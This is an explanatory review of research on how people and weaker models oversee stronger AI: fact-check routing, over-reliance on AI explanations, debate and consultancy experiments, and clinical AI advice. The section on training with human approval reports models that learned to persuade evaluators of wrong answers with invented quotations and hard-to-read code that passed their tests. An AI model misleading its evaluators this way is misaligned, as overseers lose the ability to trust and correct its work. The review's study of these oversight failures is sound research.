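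The method works only if the reviewer is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Gemma 4 31B was nearly always fully confident in Mahmud's test, so it would have sent people almost no items. The method also depends on people getting enough of the uncertain items right.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured the gain on, which probably overstates the gain a little. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, so the gain didn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

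### What to show the raters

The researchers then gave people the assistant's help on the uncertain sentences. This was a hard test because the assistant was less accurate on the 280 sentences than the people it was advising.

The study divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two opposing versions of it. Raters received several warnings that the output could mislead them.

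To measure over-reliance, Jain and colleagues separated the sentences the assistant had judged correctly from those it had misjudged. Ideally, its help would raise raters' accuracy on the first set without lowering it on the second. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in five of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
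| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. (The 71.3% in the first row is the accuracy of individual raters on part of the set, and only happens to match the majority vote's accuracy on all 280 sentences.)

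Showing raters the assistant's reasoning along with its judgment helped them most when the assistant was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent the harm. Wrong judgments shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate.

Showing raters the assistant's evidence without its verdict helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. If the assistant had found the right web page but misread it, a rater might still have drawn the correct conclusion. Search results alone made no significant difference, so the assistant's selection of quotations seems to have been what helped.

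Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences. With nine forms to compare, some of that gain may have been luck. The gain also wasn't significantly larger than the one from reasoning with judgments.

In the debate group, one fact-check argued that the sentence was accurate and the other argued that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the assistant was right. Raters had to read twice as much text as in any other group and may have ignored it. The assistant had no training in arguing both sides, so this was a weak test of debate as an oversight method.

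What raters should see depends on how often the assistant is right. If raters kept responding as they did here, showing them the assistant's reasoning and judgments would make them more accurate than showing them evidence alone once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. But on easy sentences, where the assistant was right 90% of the time, raters who saw its reasoning and judgments would be right only about 82% of the time, so it would be better to accept the assistant's verdict without using raters.

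Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters did better on the sentences the assistant had misjudged, but those who saw its reasoning and judgments still relied on them too much. All forms of help also made raters slower.

### Practised raters

To combine evidence with majority voting, the researchers repeated the evidence test with about six ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

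Evidence may not deserve all the credit for those two points. The repeat was open to people who had taken part in the earlier experiments, so some of them had more practice. A later wave compared practised raters with and without help:

| People's ratings used for the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| None (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Repeat, with evidence | 91.3% |
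| Later wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Later wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Later wave, with reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
| Later wave, with reasoning, judgments and confidence | 88.9% |

The later wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes majority votes less reliable, so comparisons within that wave are the safest. In that wave, evidence added almost nothing to accuracy. On the 280 sentences, individual raters scored 74.1% without help and 70.0% when they saw reasoning, judgments and confidence, a significant drop. They were still more accurate than the assistant on those sentences, so routing still worked.

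Unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences. They may have learned from these experiments or from other fact-checking work, and the better raters may have been more likely to return. Jain and colleagues call the right combination of people and AI a "moving target" because help that suits beginners can hold back more skilled people.

The study tested one assistant on one task, with crowd raters rather than professional fact-checkers. Its comparison of what to show people mainly used sentences chosen because the assistant was unsure about them. This comparison supports hiding the verdict in those cases, but it is weaker evidence about assistants that are usually right or about expert reviewers.

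### Convincing explanations of false claims

Two earlier experiments had found that AI fact-checks could mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims written to fool readers. Half the claims were true. Some workers saw explanations by ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time, and others saw the ten Wikipedia passages ChatGPT had worked from.

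| What workers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers who read the explanation were right 74% of the time overall, about the same as the 73% for those who read the passages. The explanation readers took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the two groups' accuracy differed greatly when ChatGPT was wrong.

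ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims when it had the Wikipedia passages, but only 59.5% without them. People who had no help were right about 59%. ChatGPT's advantage over them therefore came from the passages, which the researchers could also show to people directly.

Having ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but made people less accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. Torre ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated the false ranking as if Wikipedia supported it, which misled some workers.

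When people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, it was most often because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. Without the passages, they had little else to judge by. Accuracy on these claims was 35% with the explanation alone and 43% with the passages added, but with only 16 workers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### True headlines that people stopped believing

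In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 40 political headlines with 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT said false | ChatGPT was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
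| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT gave the right verdict on only 21 of the 40 headlines, so it wasn't clearly a stronger reviewer than the participants. But its "false" verdicts were informative, since 18 of the 22 were right.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. This equals informedness if disbelieving a headline counts as rejecting it. ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change discernment. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 percentage points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. With so few headlines in each group, these effect sizes may not carry over to other news.

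Fact-checks written by a person raised discernment by 18 points. That person was one of the researchers, who wrote them to state clearly whether each headline was true and whether its publisher was trustworthy. The team also tested them a year after it tested ChatGPT's. The comparison therefore shows that clear, correct fact-checks can help, but it doesn't show that people believe a person more than an AI that gives the same message.

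DeVerna and others conclude in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) that even models that can reason at length and search the web need curated reference material to check political claims reliably.

### Explanations with and without evidence

More recent experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on whether people can check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people reviewed answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three passages selected by a search program, or an explanation by a language model.

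The paper reports overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. From these, it's possible to estimate how many errors they caught:

| What people could consult | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Informedness | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 0.65 | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 0.65 | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 0.39 | 25 seconds |

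Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were correct and people with explanations accepted nearly everything. The researchers had told participants that a second AI would check each answer, but actually asked it to justify the answer, though it sometimes pointed out an error anyway. The result therefore shows the danger of an assistant that argues for whatever answer it is given. An assistant that tried to find errors might do better.

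In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) placed two source documents one click away from an AI's verdict on each claim. Nearly two-thirds of the 208 participants opened both for every claim they assessed. People who also saw an explanation were no more likely to accept a wrong verdict than those who saw only the verdict and a confidence score.

This doesn't contradict the DeepMind result. Every group saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment could test the effect of adding an explanation but not of the verdict itself. Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, and those given explanations were less likely to open all the documents.

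In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations worked well on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw them agreed most often with correct answers and recovered most often from wrong ones. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

AI assistance also helped reviewers in legal work. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked such cases with an AI assistant generally did better than either unaided reviewers or the assistant alone. They sometimes followed wrong advice on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they gained more from correct advice.

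Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting they don't know. In five experiments described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost never suspended judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Unlike the bonus in the DeepMind study, paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people without AI.

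### Routing and independent votes on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried routing on a wider range of problems, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be acting deceptively. Rishub Jain, who also worked on the DeepMind study, led the project. The researchers chose the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, which the DeepMind study hadn't done.

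OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. Routing each item to either the AI or the people reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone so small that the study had almost no chance of distinguishing it from luck. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%.

On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. This is unfortunate for oversight, because people and the AI tended to make different errors on two of the three deception datasets, and better routing could have taken advantage of the difference.

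Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on items where it had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17 points when the AI was right and 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The researchers call this over-reliance, but people did no worse with wrong suggestions than without them, so it doesn't meet the definition used here.

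Another way to use a stronger reviewer is to keep its verdict hidden until a person has decided. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Beyond AI advice*, using data from ten earlier experiments on subjects ranging from news headlines to medical images. If a person and the AI agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict breaks the tie.

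This was 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than showing people the AI's advice. Advice did worse because people couldn't tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough and, overall, relied on it too little. When the AI correctly disagreed with them, they changed their answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, the independent vote was also 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The vote was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also took more human work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the task.

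## People and weak models judging a persuasive stronger model

Most people in the fact-checking studies could judge a claim once they had the right evidence. People who lack the knowledge to weigh the evidence depend more on the AI model they are judging. The model's answer can inform them by pointing to something they can check, or it can merely convince them. Either way they become more confident, and if the model is usually right they also become more accurate. As in the fact-checking studies, the difference shows when the model is wrong. Another useful test is whether people do better than someone who accepts all of the model's answers.

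### Knowing the answer or deferring

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging early experiment in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant made by Anthropic. Some questions came from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The others were about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

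| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |

People using the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant did alone. But only four people worked on each set of questions. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group who had scored well above the assistant without help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the assistant.

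In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger assistant, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

Longer conversations with the assistant more often ended in wrong answers. One might expect the reverse if people had succeeded by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants instead often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. The message counts are only weak evidence for this, since a hard question could lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer.

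A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose people either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To score 57% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they then took the assistant's answer to every other question, and it answered about 57% of those correctly, they would score about 76%. They actually scored 75%. The close match is partly luck, because the assistant was probably less accurate on the questions people couldn't answer themselves.

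The same calculation shows why the strategy stops working. It would add only about two percentage points to the accuracy of an assistant that was right 95% of the time, and nothing if the assistant knew everything the people knew.

On the story questions, by contrast, people couldn't have known the answers beforehand, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between a conversation's length and its success. Several participants asked the assistant for a quotation and then searched the story for it. Here the assistant seems to have informed them by telling them where to look.

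### Two experiments with unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then chose two-choice questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the first experiment in full in a longer version of the paper. They gave 192 people four questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two possible answers to a question.

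| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat | 69% |
| People after the chat and the two arguments | 73% |
| Model, asked directly | 75% |

The chat helped people, but those who saw no arguments did significantly worse than they would have by always accepting the model's direct answer. The two arguments made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. The arguments didn't significantly raise accuracy overall.

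Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had earlier answered wrongly, and only 72 got theirs right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model supported the right answer this time. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't expose a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives people competently.

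The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant went through these steps:

1. They read the question and estimated the probability of each answer.
2. They read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate.
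3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI chatbots.
4. They gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research in order to check its answer.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so people were no more accurate than it was, even after well over a thousand hours of research. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the suggestions did slightly worse. The gap disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer.

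People became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research. Both increases occurred even when the answer was wrong, though they were smaller. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Finding no contradiction is a good reason for more confidence only if the research would probably have revealed one, and here it often wouldn't have. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. Another possible explanation is that a quick search on these questions misleads laypeople, whatever they believe beforehand.

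Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped people who were poor at the research and hindered those who were good at it. But the researchers recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and ten people are too few to be sure.

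### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model to earn people's approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They expected that sounding right would sometimes be easier for the model than being right.

They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a story of about 5,000 words, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stand-ins for human approval:

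- a reward model that predicted people's ratings of arguments about similar stories
- a reward model that predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general
- for programs, the two easiest tests, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests

People then judged outputs from the models before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

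| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct, the models improved and their errors misled people far less often.

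Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case it invented quotations with figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so people relied on their own tests, but some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Training had therefore removed some of the signs that had helped people in other experiments catch a model's mistakes.

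These models weren't more capable than the evaluators overall. Each had only about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much of people's disadvantage came from the time limits. The experiment is about a model that becomes more persuasive without becoming more knowledgeable.

### The dispute over the training setup

Other researchers later examined the training code and argued that the result came largely from flaws in the setup. In the story task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument but not the story, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, and GPT-4o judged only about one question in eight to be answerable from that. Under these conditions, the model could learn to argue persuasively without learning to answer correctly.

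The critics reran the training that used general chatbot preferences, but they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the model's reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

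The original team replied that the flaws were part of the design. They said that real evaluators often don't have time to read a long source, and that a reward model without access to the story was meant to imitate them. They added that developers with limited computing power also commonly truncate long texts, and that the team had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people.

The reply is a fair defence of the weak reward model, but the paper didn't report that the model in training usually couldn't see the information it needed. The critics didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

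The experiment still shows that a model can learn to persuade an automatic grader and that this skill can carry over to people. But it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when both the model and the grader have the information they need.

### Consultancy and debate

If a persuasive model can mislead a judge, a second model might expose it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned and the judge may ask it questions.

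In most such experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, however much the consultant knows. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges have been less accurate under this kind of consultancy than under debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

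The longer paper by Recchia and colleagues summarises two experiments from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. But in debates, more persuasive models helped the judge. However, the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit may have come from the quotations.

Kenton and colleagues used weak models as judges and also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. This is closer to how people use AI. It is also harder for debate to beat, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right as often as the consultant is. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong and worse when it was right.

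In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with a leading model.

In a newer experiment, debate helped people but generally didn't help weaker models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, compared with about 50% after consultancy.

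The starting figure was so low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. After the debate, people still scored not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison doesn't show that debate beats an honest adviser.

Most of the weaker models gained little or nothing from the debates. When the researchers gave the models no starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. At 85%, both already knew far more about these subjects than the people did, so they had less to learn from a debate and could lose more accuracy.

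### A critic for code and logic problems

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy. In both, a stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem and solution judged whether the solution was correct. Debate added a second copy of the stronger model as a critic, which decided for itself whether to agree with the proposer and argued for its view.

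The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. The F1 score for a verdict of "incorrect" is the harmonic mean of its precision and its catch rate. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 score for "correct", so a judge can't do well by giving the same verdict every time.

| Debater and judge | Problems | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
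|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

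The first three gains were statistically significant, but the last two differences were not. A simpler judge prompt reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy. The figures for checking come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message changed almost nothing.

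According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. It wasn't enough for the debater to be better at solving the problems, since its lead in solving was larger in the smaller Qwen pair, where debate had no effect, than in the larger Qwen pair, where it helped.

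A post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes an example of each outcome. In one task, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The proposer's program treated a total of 3 as possible for three points. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point's subtree has three points and the other two subtrees have one each. The judge, which had accepted the program when there was no critic, worked through the example and rejected it.

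In the other example, the critic in the larger gpt-oss model correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge falsely claimed in a table of checks that the program handled zero as a special case, and confidently dismissed the objection. Here the judge used a confabulation to defend faulty work rather than to condemn sound work.

The experiment has only five pairs, so it can't show which of the two conditions matters more, or whether both just reflect more capable judges. The three successful judges also ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict alone with about the same accuracy.

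A judge is useful mainly when the developer doesn't trust the stronger model, and the experiment didn't test that situation. The critic could take the side it thought was right, and its mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions, not invented faults. A critic that had learned to win approval, like the models Wen and colleagues trained, would be a much harder test of whether the judges were really checking.

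## Doctors advised by AI

People judging a stronger model's work often do no better than someone who accepts all of it. Much the same happens when an AI advises people on their own decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

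The table gives the pooled differences as Hedges' g, which expresses each difference as a number of standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

| How the combination compared | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, where that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
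| With the better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| With the better of the two, on choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, on creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with an AI's help than alone, but when the AI was better than they were at the task, it usually did better without them. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged about 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. With the birds, their accuracy rose from 81% to 90%, higher than either the people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but they didn't test this.

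Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. Opposite effects could have cancelled out, since in DeepMind's fact-checking study the assistant's reasoning helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The results also varied greatly between experiments, most of which predate today's language models.

Medicine seems to fit the pattern. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics. Individual trials are more informative because they differ in how the AI took part in the decision.

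### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known trial used GPT-4 in late 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

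Doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so GPT-4 probably helped modestly at most. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

By this measure GPT-4 was clearly more capable than the doctors, though it was a chatbot they could consult, not a reviewer of their finished work. The 92% comes from only three runs on six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 had used such a chatbot less than once a month, if at all. The scoring rewarded fully written arguments, which may have favoured a model that writes easily. People had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

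Later trials were more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions, most with no single right answer, about how to manage five patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a doctor, because poor prompting might have caused the earlier result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested spoken advice during a consultation and found signs of over-reliance. It notes that other recent studies suggest larger benefits when doctors have training in AI or a workflow built for collaboration.

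### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or overlook a problem that the system didn't flag. The bias long predates language models, and researchers first described it in aviation. In one study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong reading of a heart trace in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

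*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors trained in AI would resist bad advice from it. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases.

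| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases. If the doctors did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, their reasoning scores on the other three must have fallen by more than 20 points.

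The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have alone. All the doctors had also taken the course, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The course didn't prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it. An adviser that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than any a hospital would knowingly use.

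Other experiments do include an unaided comparison. Sánchez describes one in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They had apparently taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance, much as the language-model judges did with the "in force" line. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their unaided level.

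Experience only partly protects doctors from bad advice. In a third experiment in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI. The least experienced chose the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The same bad advice misled doctors about as much when researchers presented it as coming from a human expert.

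Relying on an AI may also weaken the skills a doctor needs to check it. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

### Mammograms in Sweden

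The clearest success is a Swedish trial called MASAI, in which about 106,000 women had either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- or intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. The figures below are from Sánchez's review, with informedness calculated from them.

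| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women with a positive result | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Informedness | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The AI improved the catch rate without raising the false rejection rate, and it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

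The catch rate in this trial is the share of known cancers that screening found. The rest were diagnosed between screenings. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. The number diagnosed between screenings fell by 12%, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill, and finding those would raise the catch rate without helping anyone. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. It also tested only one AI system in one national programme.

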